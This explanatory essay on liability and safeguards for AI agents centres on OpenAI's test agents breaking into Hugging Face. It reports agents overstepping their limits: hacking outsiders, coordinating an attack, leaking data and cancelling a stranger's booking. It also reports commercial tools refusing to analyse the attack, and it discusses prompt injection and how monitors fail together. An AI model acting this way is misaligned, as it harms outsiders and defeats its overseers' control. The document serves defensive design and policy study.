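Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for the complete records of the agents' actions, so that researchers could study them, and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

Hugging Face later indicated that it would not sue, and Nvidia agreed to buy it in September, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). None of these accounts records a payment from OpenAI to Hugging Face. As far as the public record shows, Hugging Face has paid for its own repairs. OpenAI has also had costs from its investigation and from a pause in training its latest models.

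Delangue wanted the computing power for the Hugging Face community, so it would not have been ordinary compensation either. A customer who spent a day replacing passwords would have got nothing from it directly. Customers also had no control over whether Hugging Face sued.

### The Medicare portal and other outsiders

OpenAI's agents targeted Australia's Medicare portal, a government website containing health information, according to Dickinson Wright. The firm does not report that the agents obtained any patient's records. Patients had even less connection to the test than Hugging Face did, because they were dealing with a government rather than a technology company. They also had more to lose from a leak, since a medical history can't be replaced like a stolen credential. The firm mentions US health privacy law as a possible source of liability, though an Australian patient would presumably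 start with Australian law.

OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties". One possible victim is RubyGems, a registry that programmers download software from. It suspended new sign-ups in May 2026 after an attack involving hundreds of packages. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI says it is investigating. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's agents had harmed an outsider two months before the Hugging Face break-in.

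### Seven layers

Suppose a company is training agents to find security flaws in the website of an invented bank. For defence in depth, so that no single failure harms an outsider, it could use seven layers:

| Layer | What the company does | Failure it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | Gives each agent a login for the invented bank and nothing else | The agent misreads its task or follows a bad instruction |
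| Isolation | Runs the agents on machines with no live systems or real data | The agent uses its permissions in a way nobody foresaw |
| Network limits | Blocks all connections except those on a short list, using equipment the agents can't change | The isolation has a gap |
| Monitoring | Records the agents' actions on a separate system that alerts staff | Another safeguard fails without anyone noticing |
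| Ability to stop | Keeps one control that ends every run and cancels every login | Staff know about a problem, but the agents are still running |
| Notice to outsiders | Warns everyone the agents may have reached | The people at risk don't know what to protect |
| Recovery | Restores data, replaces credentials and pays for repairs | The harm has already happened |

Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends that an agent start with no permissions, that someone explicitly allow each action, and that the permission expire when the task ends. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from any person's. The company running the agents could then tell which one had tried to open a real bank's website, and cancel that agent's login without disabling the rest.

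Microsoft sorts safeguards into four layers. The model layer is the model's training, which makes some actions less likely but can't rule them out. The safety system filters and logs what happens while the agent runs. The application layer sets the agent's tools, permissions and approval gates, and Microsoft considers it decisive because it is the only layer that builders fully control. The positioning layer is what users are told about the agent. It does little to protect outsiders. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's test agents, so it would never have seen a warning to their users.

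Monitoring is harder than it looks from the table. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that agents often do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail. Companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Alerts also don't help unless someone acts on them. When an agent connects to an unknown outside system, ordinary software could stop the run immediately and let staff decide afterwards whether to restart it. This would interrupt some harmless runs, but that is a minor harm compared with a possible attack on an outsider.

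The stop control has to work without the model's cooperation, as Summer Yue found when her assistant kept deleting emails. With 1,200 agents, it also has to stop all of them at once. Staff on a night shift should have the authority to use it without first finding an executive.

Companies that believe their agents can't reach anyone can easily forget to plan for notifying outsiders. An operator should decide beforehand who will send a warning and how strong a suspicion is enough to send one. The first message can be short, as long as it tells the outsider which systems the agents may have reached, when, and whether they are still active. Waiting for a complete investigation would leave the outsider's stolen credentials usable.

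Recovery can replace those credentials but can't undo a leak, so the preventive layers matter most for private information.

### When the layers fail together

Suppose three layers each miss 30% of dangerous errors. If their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by another, then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of those errors get past all three.

Now suppose that one error in five is of a kind on which the layers fail together, so that either all three catch it or all three miss it. Three layers protect against such an error no better than one, and 30% of these errors get through. The overall share is

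0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.0816,

or about 8.2%. Out of 1,000 errors, about 82 now get through instead of 27, and 60 of those 82 come from the shared weakness.

A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the figure only to about 6.6%, and adding more layers like it could never bring the figure below 6%. If the operator instead kept three layers and halved the shared kind of error, from one in five to one in ten, about 5.4% would get through. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured them for OpenAI's safeguards, but they show why an operator should look for weaknesses its layers share before adding another.

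Safeguards can fail together when they share a technical component. If the agent and the system that monitors it use the same model, an argument that misleads one may also mislead the other. If a single administrator's account controls the network rules, the logs and the stop button, a person or agent that gets into the account can disable all three.

A mistaken belief can also weaken several safeguards at once. A team that wrongly believes its test is isolated may make the models less cautious, watch them less closely and prepare no warning for outsiders. OpenAI did reduce its models' refusals, but the news and legal accounts do not establish that it neglected monitoring or preparations to warn outsiders. Keith reports that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had isolated the environment adequately, monitored the agents' behaviour and acted quickly enough after discovering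 what they were doing.

The agents were not independent either. Around 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack. If each had separately had a one-in-a-thousand chance of joining, about one would have. They shared a developer and a test, and they could exchange messages, so testing one agent alone would have been a poor guide to what the group might do.

During Hugging Face's recovery, the commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attack. Buying another tool with the same restriction would not have helped. An open model worked because Hugging Face could run it on its own systems.

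### Negligence towards a stranger

Contracts and product liability law, which matter when a chatbot misleads a customer, may offer little to a stranger whose servers an agent attacks. A negligence claim does not require a contract. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official who spoke on the same panel as Mehta, listed what a claimant generally has to show: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Rieke said lawyers would pursue the company, not the model.

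If Hugging Face had sued, causation would probably have been the easiest point to prove, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents were responsible. The main dispute would have been over precautions, where Hugging Face would have needed to show that a careful developer would have isolated the agents better, or noticed and stopped them sooner. It might also have had to argue over which losses it could recover, since courts are often reluctant to award compensation for purely financial loss when the parties had no prior relationship.

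The harm must also have been foreseeable, which usually means the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. OpenAI had asked the agents to practise hacking, so it would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a break-in if they got out, even if it could not have predicted the route or the victim.

In May 2026, a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper on harder cases. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a Business Times column by a senior official at Singapore's government technology agency, retells the paper's central example. A woman tells her assistant to book a class at midnight. The assistant can't get her data because a server is down for maintenance, so it hacks the server and leaks other people's personal information. In its recorded reasoning, the assistant acknowledged that it would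 normally check with her first, but it assumed that she was asleep and that the class might fill up. Three months after the paper was published, the gym assistant in Australia similarly cancelled a stranger's reservation.

Each element of negligence is hard to prove here. The model's developer has never heard of the company whose server the assistant attacked, so a court may doubt that the developer owed that company a duty of care. A business that supplies a booking assistant can foresee a wrong booking more easily than a cyberattack. The cause might be the user's instruction, a gap in the supplier's safety rules or something in the model's training, and the people whose data leaked can't inspect the logs to find out which.

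Existing case law helps only a little. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case, a faulty trading algorithm sold cryptocurrency at 250 times the market rate, and the court looked at what its programmer had intended. This approach worked because the algorithm did exactly what its code specified. A programmer's intentions are a much weaker guide to what a language model will do. The Hugging Face case is simpler than the class booking in one respect. OpenAI built the models, ran them and set the task, so the victim didn't have to work out which of five companies to blame.

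One response is to make certain companies pay for accidents whether or not they were careless. The Business Times' columnist objects that this creates moral hazard, because a company that tested its agent thoroughly would face the same liability as one that didn't. But the careful company would have fewer accidents to pay for. If $1 million of testing cuts the chance of a $50 million accident from 10% to 4%, the company's expected liability falls from $5 million to $2 million, which saves it more than the testing cost.

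The incentive fails when the company can't pay. A start-up with $2 million in assets can lose only $2 million, so the same testing would reduce its expected bill by just $120,000. Mandatory insurance could help, and the panel in Washington discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, which sets rules for insurance and liability in the US nuclear power industry. Insurers would find it hard to set premiums, because the technology changes quickly and a single flaw shared by different companies' systems could produce many claims in the same week.

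### Intent in US computer-crime law

In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court treated the shopping assistant as the customer's tool. OpenAI's agents had no customer, so by the same reasoning OpenAI is the obvious party to hold responsible. But the anti-hacking law in that case, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), requires intentional access, and a company that believed its agents were confined to a test did not intend them to enter Hugging Face. Dickinson Wright points out that it is hard to prove intent or knowledge against a company that had no idea what its agents were doing.

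Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, is testing a way around this. It sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September under the state's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. LASST claims that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Willful blindness means deliberately choosing not to confirm a suspicion. LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable the agents' cyber safeguards and to give the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

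Those decisions show that OpenAI wanted agents that could hack, but not that it wanted them to hack Hugging Face. LASST alleges that there were earlier warnings, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Evidence of those warnings would bring LASST closer to proving knowledge. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

LASST says that, to its knowledge, no AI agent has hacked it, so it may not be entitled to bring the claim. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue because Hugging Face would not. LASST wants an injunction that would bar OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access. Such a court order might protect future victims, but it would not reimburse Hugging Face for the July break-in.

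### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill that would reduce the need to prove intent. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the CFAA would cover an operator who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face criminal and civil liability for failing to build in reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators or developers.

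OpenAI would fall under both rules. It ran the agents knowingly, and it knew they could hack because it was testing that ability, so a court would have to decide whether its safeguards were reasonable. The operator's rule is less clear, at least in MeriTalk's summary, because recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and software has no state of mind for a court to examine. The rule makes more sense if it requires the operator to have been reckless.

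Hawley's explanation supports that reading. He said users should be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He expects companies to train more carefully if they know they will have to pay for the damage. The White House prefers voluntary commitments.

The bill had not become law by early December. MeriTalk's headline says the senators introduced it, but their own press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they announced it. On 18 November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it as a proposal, beside a similar House bill called the CLAIM Act. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

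Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That is short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Hawley's sponsorship may attract some Republicans.

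Two other bills are easy to confuse with it. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards, including defence in depth, for organisations that use agents. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is about verified agents' access to online platforms, so it has more to do with Amazon's dispute with Perplexity than with hacking.

### Should the law presume intent?

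Participants in the October panel warned against treating an agent's unlawful act as proof that its developer intended it. Crimes generally require proof of a particular state of mind, although some statutes accept recklessness. The messages between OpenAI's agents may show in detail how the attack developed, but they don't show what any employee knew at the time.

If the law presumed intent, it would also treat very different people alike. One developer may have ignored repeated warnings, while another tested carefully and missed a flaw. A third may have published an open model that several strangers then modified, and a fourth may have supplied an agent to a customer who told it to break into a rival's computer. Each of them would have to prove their innocence because of something a program did.

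An automatic presumption of guilt could also discourage disclosure. Hugging Face benefited from learning within days whose agents had attacked it. Under such a presumption, a developer that reported its own agents' break-in would be supplying proof of the act and would then be presumed guilty, so it would have a strong reason to say nothing until an investigator found out.

The opposing argument is that a company could avoid liability by not looking for problems. It holds the logs and test results, which a victim may never see. But under the doctrines of wilful blindness and recklessness, prosecutors can already rely on warnings that staff ignored, and negligence requires no proof of intent. In a claim for compensation, a court could presume that the developer was careless and let it use its records to show otherwise. A developer that lost such a claim would owe damages, but nobody would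 go to prison.

Since July, a developer who gives hacking tasks to hundreds of agents, with only one barrier between the agents and the internet, can no longer plausibly claim that nobody had thought of the danger.

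## Choosing an architecture from the three answers

The Hugging Face break-in happened because of a wrong belief about whom OpenAI's agents could reach. Before running an agent for the first time, an operator can test such beliefs by writing down who can instruct it, whom it can affect and who would bear the consequences of its mistakes. Those answers are enough to make a first choice between a solo architecture, a supervised one and defence in depth.

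### The procedure

The operator begins by listing every channel through which text reaches the model and noting who can write to each one. Web pages, files, saved memories, messages from other agents and free-text boxes in the company's own records are easier to miss than chat messages and email. For example, a note that a customer types into an order form may stay in a database for weeks and reach the model only when the agent looks up the order. For complicated systems, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through each workflow to see where it could end up.

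Next, the operator lists every action the agent's credentials allow and the people each action can reach. The list should start from the credentials, not the task, because credentials can allow more than the task needs. PocketOS's token for managing web domains, for example, could also delete storage. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorised. The operator should remove any permission that nobody has a reason to authorise.

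The operator then takes the worst plausible error and traces the loss from the person who suffers it first to whoever pays in the end. A plausible error is one the agent could make by misreading a request or obeying a single hostile message. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) suggests assigning responsibility with a table that has a row for each scenario and a column for each party. The same layout works for losses, and an empty operator column is a warning that the operator bears none of them.

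The answers lead to an architecture by this rule:

| Architecture | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Solo | The same people instruct the agent, feel its effects and pay for its errors, and any loss is small or reversible |
| Supervised | The agent affects other people, but it takes few enough consequential actions for someone to review each one properly |
| Defence in depth | Outsiders can write text that the agent may act on, or the people affected cannot consent, or a serious loss would be irreversible, or there are too many actions to review |

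The operator should first check the four conditions for defence in depth, because any one of them is enough. This is a rule of thumb drawn from the cases, and nobody has measured how well it works.

Text from outsiders matters only if the agent can do harm with it, so an agent that reads strangers' email but can only label it does not need several layers of protection. Consent requires that people know an agent is involved and have a reasonable alternative, such as dealing with a person.

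The rule is more practical to apply to each kind of action than to a whole agent. Most useful assistants read something a stranger wrote, so applying it to whole agents would put most of them under defence in depth. Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, did something similar with its IT support agent, according to IMDA. Before launch, it scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

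Dayos also lets the agent handle system access requests without an engineer, reasoning that the company can reverse the result. A reviewer checks a sample of these decisions every two weeks. If the agent mistakenly gives an employee access to a confidential file, the company can withdraw the access, but the employee may already have read the file. Dayos might have put these requests in a stricter group if it had also asked who each action could affect.

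### One assistant, three deployments

Suppose a developer is building an assistant that sends email and issues refunds for a company that sells walking holidays. The model and the code stay the same throughout, but the people around them change.

At first, only the developer uses the assistant. She is the only customer of its test shop, and the payment account holds $200 of her own money. The assistant can email only two addresses, both hers. At worst, it refunds the same order until the account is empty, which moves her money back to her own card and costs her some processing fees. A solo architecture is fine. If the email tool could send to any address, she would have to write "anyone" in her second list, however she planned to use the tool.

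The company then gives the assistant to its ten employees, and a supervised architecture fits this use. An employee picks a booking and a reason from a menu, the assistant works out the refund and writes the email, and a colleague approves both. The team handles about 1,000 refunds a month, or five per employee each working day. At two minutes per refund, each employee spends about ten minutes a day on reviews. The worst plausible error is sending a customer's $2,000 refund to the wrong bank account, which the company can fix by paying again. Customers know about the assistant and can ask for an employee to handle the refund instead.

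If employees start pasting customers' emails into the assistant to save time, strangers' text will reach an agent that can move money. The company will then need defence in depth, even though nobody has changed the agent's tools or its list of users.

Finally, the company puts the assistant on its website. Anyone can now write to it, and it sends 20,000 emails a month. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 667 hours, more than four full-time jobs at a company of ten. A customer's booking may include the passport number of a friend who has never agreed to anything. If the assistant emails that number to a stranger, nobody can take it back. All four conditions for defence in depth hold, so the company needs layers like those for an airline's refund chatbot.

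| | Builder alone | Ten-person team | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get text to the model | The builder | Ten employees | Anyone |
| Whom it can reach | The builder | Customers | Customers, their companions and anyone with an email address |
| Worst plausible error | Repeated refunds to her own card | A $2,000 refund to the wrong account | A passport number sent to a stranger |
| Who loses first | The builder | The customer | The customer's friend |
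| Who pays in the end | The builder | The company if it pays again, otherwise the customer | Mostly the friend |
| Architecture | Solo | Supervised | Defence in depth |

IMDA describes a similar change at Stability Solutions, a data company based in the United States and Singapore. Its 26 internal agents had access to as much of the company's information as possible. When the company built Howard, its first agent for outsiders, it gave Howard a separate, selected set of data and had employees check each outside message before Howard received it. The company expects to drop this check as Howard becomes safer and more reliable. But Howard would still receive messages from strangers, so the company should put another safeguard in place first.

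### Why it matters who pays

Knowing who pays for a mistake also helps predict whether the operator will buy the safeguards the rule calls for. Suppose the ten-person team's assistant issues 1,000 refunds a month and sends an average of two to the wrong account. At $2,000 per error, the expected loss is $4,000 a month. Each review costs $1 in staff time, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors. Reviewing every refund therefore costs $1,000 a month and prevents $2,800 in expected losses.

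The company gets that saving only if it bears the losses. When a $2,000 refund is misdirected, the company bears the loss if it pays the customer again, and the customer bears it if the company refuses. Suppose the company's terms and the trouble of complaining leave customers with 80% of these losses. Review then saves the company only $560 a month and still costs $1,000, so a company that looks only at its own accounts will not buy it. Its customers then lose $2,240 a month that review would have saved them.

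In general, review pays for the operator when

*s* × *c* × *p* × *L* > *k*,

where *s* is the operator's share of the losses, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, *p* is the error rate, *L* is the loss per error and *k* is the cost of reviewing one action. With these figures, *s* must exceed 1 ÷ (0.7 × 0.002 × 2,000), or about 36%.

These figures are invented, and a 70% catch rate may be generous. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, review would save $544 of the $4,000, and even an operator who bore every loss would lose money on it. Reviewers in this example have to catch at least a quarter of the errors to justify their cost, so the quality of the approval screen matters as much as the decision to have one.

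Selective review can help when the operator bears only a small share of the losses. Suppose the 100 largest refunds account for $3,200 of the expected loss. Reviewing only those costs $100 and prevents $2,240 in losses. A company that bears 20% of the losses would save $448, so the review would still be worth paying for. Customers would be better off than under a policy of reviewing every refund, which the company would have no financial reason to follow.

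Mo and colleagues argue that parties with more responsibility work harder to manage risk because they want to avoid the consequences. They offer this as part of a conceptual framework and do not test it on agents. They also recommend transferring high risks to someone else, as companies do with insurance. But an operator that passes 80% of its losses to an insurer has as little reason to pay for review as one that leaves the same share with customers, unless the insurer charges operators less if they review.

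Some errors benefit the operator. If the assistant wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the company keeps $2,000 that it owed. To catch the mistake, the company would have to pay a reviewer and then pay the refund. A company that wants to treat its customers fairly should therefore review refusals as well as payments, and a regulator should look at the refusals first.

A modest expected loss can also include a rare disaster. At 1,000 actions a month, an error that happens once in a million actions and costs $4 million produces the same average loss of $4,000 a month. It would happen about once every 83 years, so the operator may expect never to see it, but a small company could not pay for it if it did happen. The possibility of a serious irreversible loss is therefore enough to call for defence in depth, however small the average loss.

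### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest of the published schemes for deciding how much freedom to give an agent. It is a precaution against prompt injection, for use until researchers can reliably detect such attacks. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
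- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta but widened the last property to include agents that delete files without sending anything. An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check.

Meta's main example is a prompt injection in a spam message that makes an email assistant forward private mail. The developer can stop the attack by removing any one of the properties: the assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, have no access to private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change its properties during a session. It can browse the web first, for example, and gain access to internal systems after the software has switched off the agent's outside communication.

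An operator can apply the rule in a few minutes, and it limits what a successful attack can do. Meta says the rule does not protect against agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. The PocketOS agent could access and delete production data, but nobody has reported that it read anything hostile. It would have complied with the rule as a [BC] agent, the configuration Meta suggests for an internal coding agent that works on production systems with little human intervention.

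The rule also gives outsiders little protection. MJ Rathbun read strangers' comments and could publish articles, but it ran on an isolated machine without its operator's personal data. That made it roughly an [AC] agent, but it still harmed Shambaugh, an outsider.

### Levels and scopes

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the user's role. At Level 1, the user is an "operator", which here means the person who directs the work, not the organisation that sets the agent up. The user becomes a collaborator at Level 2 and a consultant at Level 3, where the agent leads but asks for advice. At Level 4, the user approves consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck. At Level 5, the user can only watch or press an emergency off-switch.

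Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its abilities. A highly capable agent can ask for approval before every step, while a calculator program can run all day unattended. Their scheme is useful for designing the conversation between an agent and its user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build for themselves, uses the same levels and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises.

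Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which on the holiday company's website is the customer. If a customer approves a refund to their own account, that approval satisfies Level 4 but does not protect the company, just as Shapira's approval did not protect Ash's owner.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, uses two scales. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* separates agency, meaning what an agent may do, from autonomy, meaning how far it can decide and act without a person. The matrix has four scopes:

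| Scope | What the agent can do | Scheduling example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Read information but change nothing | Finds free times, and the user books the meeting |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Make changes that a person approves | Proposes a time and sends the invitation after approval |
| 3. Supervised agency | Complete a task without approval once a person starts it | Books the best time itself |
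| 4. Full agency | Start tasks by itself | Notices that a meeting agreed on a follow-up and books it |

The name of Scope 3, "supervised agency", can mislead because a Scope 3 agent does not wait for approval. A supervised architecture is closer to Scope 2. For each scope, AWS lists controls in six areas, including identity, memory and logging, which gives engineers more guidance than the Rule of Two or Feng and colleagues' levels. AWS also advises engineers to put fixed controls outside the agent and suggests using the matrix to decide how strict those controls should be.

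Neither scale measures the agent's effect on other people. In the Scope 4 example, the agent puts a meeting in six people's calendars. AWS has the agent act with the identity of the person who wants the meeting. This establishes whose authority the agent uses, but not whether the other five people object.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework, which IMDA launched in January 2026 and expanded in May, comes closest to the full procedure. It treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. Impact depends on the agent's field of work, its access to sensitive data and outside systems, the range of its actions and whether anyone can reverse them. Likelihood depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy, its exposure to untrusted data and the complexity of its task. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus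 Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

The framework divides duties among managers, product teams, security staff and users, and advises organisations to settle obligations with their suppliers by contract, but it has no step for working out who would be left with a loss. It also suggests that an organisation define its users' responsibilities, "such as asking the user to double-check all information provided by the agent". That could leave a customer in Moffatt's position with the cost of the agent's mistake.

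Its treatment of reversibility has a similar gap. IMDA uses meeting scheduling as an example of a task where an agent's errors are easy to undo. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also puts scheduling in the second-lowest of its four risk tiers, among tasks with limited consequences. Both judgements are reasonable for an agent that manages its owner's calendar, but the Australian gym assistant was also only scheduling when it took a stranger's place, and it could not give the place back.

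Here is how the schemes would classify the holiday company's assistant:

| Scheme | Builder alone | Ten-person team | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | [C], complies | [BC], complies without any review | [ABC], needs supervision |
| Feng and colleagues' levels | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| AWS's matrix | Scope 3 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
| Singapore's framework | Low impact and likelihood | Higher impact, from customer data and payments | Higher impact and likelihood |

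AWS's matrix puts the developer's test and the public website in the same scope, because in both a person starts the task and the assistant finishes it. Feng and colleagues' levels put all three versions at the same level if the assistant always asks its user before paying. The Rule of Two clearly separates the public version from the other two, but it would allow the team's assistant to send refunds without review. Only Singapore's framework ranks the three in the same order as the procedure, but that order would be the same whether the company repaid its customers in full or not at all.

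An operator can still use the schemes together. The Rule of Two is a quick test for the first list, AWS's matrix supplies controls once the operator has chosen an architecture, and Singapore's factors help find the worst plausible error.

### Naming the people affected under the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act makes one part of the procedure a legal duty for some deployers, who must assess how certain high-risk AI systems will affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. They must name the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect in that use, and the specific harms those people could suffer. They must also describe how people will oversee the system and what the deployers will do if those harms occur, including how they will handle complaints. They must report the results to a public authority and update the assessment when it goes out of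 date.

The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. For these organisations, it covers most of the uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who receives welfare benefits. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A city council whose agent decides housing benefit claims would have to carry out the assessment, but the holiday company would not, because holiday refunds are not on the list.

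A person who uses an agent privately has no such duty either. The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. If the Australian gym assistant had run in the EU, its owner would not have been a deployer. The exemption depends on why someone uses an agent, regardless of whom it affects. It spares ordinary people a lot of paperwork, but it rests on the assumption that private use mostly affects the user, which is less true of agents than of earlier software.

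The duty has not started yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses, including Article 27, to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

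Article 27 covers who may be harmed and how they can complain, but does not require the deployer to say who will pay. A council could correctly name every group of claimants and still leave claimants to bear the cost of a wrongly refused benefit until they win an appeal.

### When a tool or a user is added

The answers are only as current as the lists they are based on. Operators often add new tools, forwarded email addresses or new kinds of customers, and any of these can change the architecture an agent needs.

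IMDA recommends that organisations decide in advance which changes will trigger a new review. Rewording a prompt might need only a light check, while changing the model or the agent's autonomy might need a full one. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify an agent's level of autonomy, and that the certificate lapse when the agent's tools or surroundings change. To cover the three questions, an operator should also review the agent when someone new can write to it or when it can reach someone new.

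People forget to report changes, so software should enforce as much of this as possible. The harness can store lists of approved senders, tools and recipients, and refuse anything else until the operator repeats the procedure. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of the three properties they involve, so that the system can allow an action, block it or ask for approval. A newly connected payment tool would then not work until someone had considered the consequences.

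GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, rolled out two coding assistants in phases to keep changes manageable. In October 2025, it gave them only to its own employees, without connections to outside tools, and limited them to less important systems. It is extending access first to developers in other government agencies and later to contractors, and is adding approved tools one at a time. The agency can ask the three questions again at each step.

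Some changes will still go undetected. The holiday company's software would not detect that an employee had begun pasting customers' emails into the assistant. An update from OpenClaw's developers let agents read every session on a gateway, so the three answers could change even for an owner who added nothing. An operator should therefore also repeat the procedure on a fixed date and after every major update.

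### Operators who grade themselves

The operator fills in the lists, picks the worst plausible error and decides whether it is reversible. An operator who wants to avoid paying for safeguards can make all of these judgments optimistically. The operator who bears only 20% of the losses has the strongest reason to understate them.

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, issue certificates for agents. The developer would submit a working agent with evidence that it stays within a stated level of autonomy, and the certifier would run its own private tests. Certification could catch a developer who falsely claims that an agent asks for approval, but not one who has left the customer's friend off the list of people affected, because the certificate covers the agent's behaviour towards its user. Feng and colleagues concede that an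 agent that can do something dangerous after one easy approval may be about as risky as one that needs no approval.

Outsiders could also ask for evidence of how well the review works. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take, since few overrides and quick decisions may mean they are approving without reading. These numbers are hard to interpret when errors are rare. If the holiday company's reviewers caught 70% of the errors, they would reject only about 1.4 refunds in 1,000, and nobody could tell from one month's results whether they were catching 70% or none. The company would learn more by adding 50 false refunds to the queue over a few months and counting how many its reviewers stopped, as Anthropic's research vendor did with dangerous commands.

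The operator's incentives would improve most if it bore the losses itself. Suppose the holiday company promises in its terms to repay every customer whose refund goes astray, within a week and without argument. Its share of those losses rises from 20% to nearly 100%, so review becomes worth paying for and an optimistic answer costs the company its own money. Customers can check the promise before booking, while nobody outside the company can check its risk assessment.

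A promise to repay does not help the friend whose passport number went to a stranger. For losses like this, someone other than the operator should check the answers before the agent runs. A consumer group or a few of the company's customers could do this without technical training, since they would only need to judge whether the list of people affected leaves anyone out.
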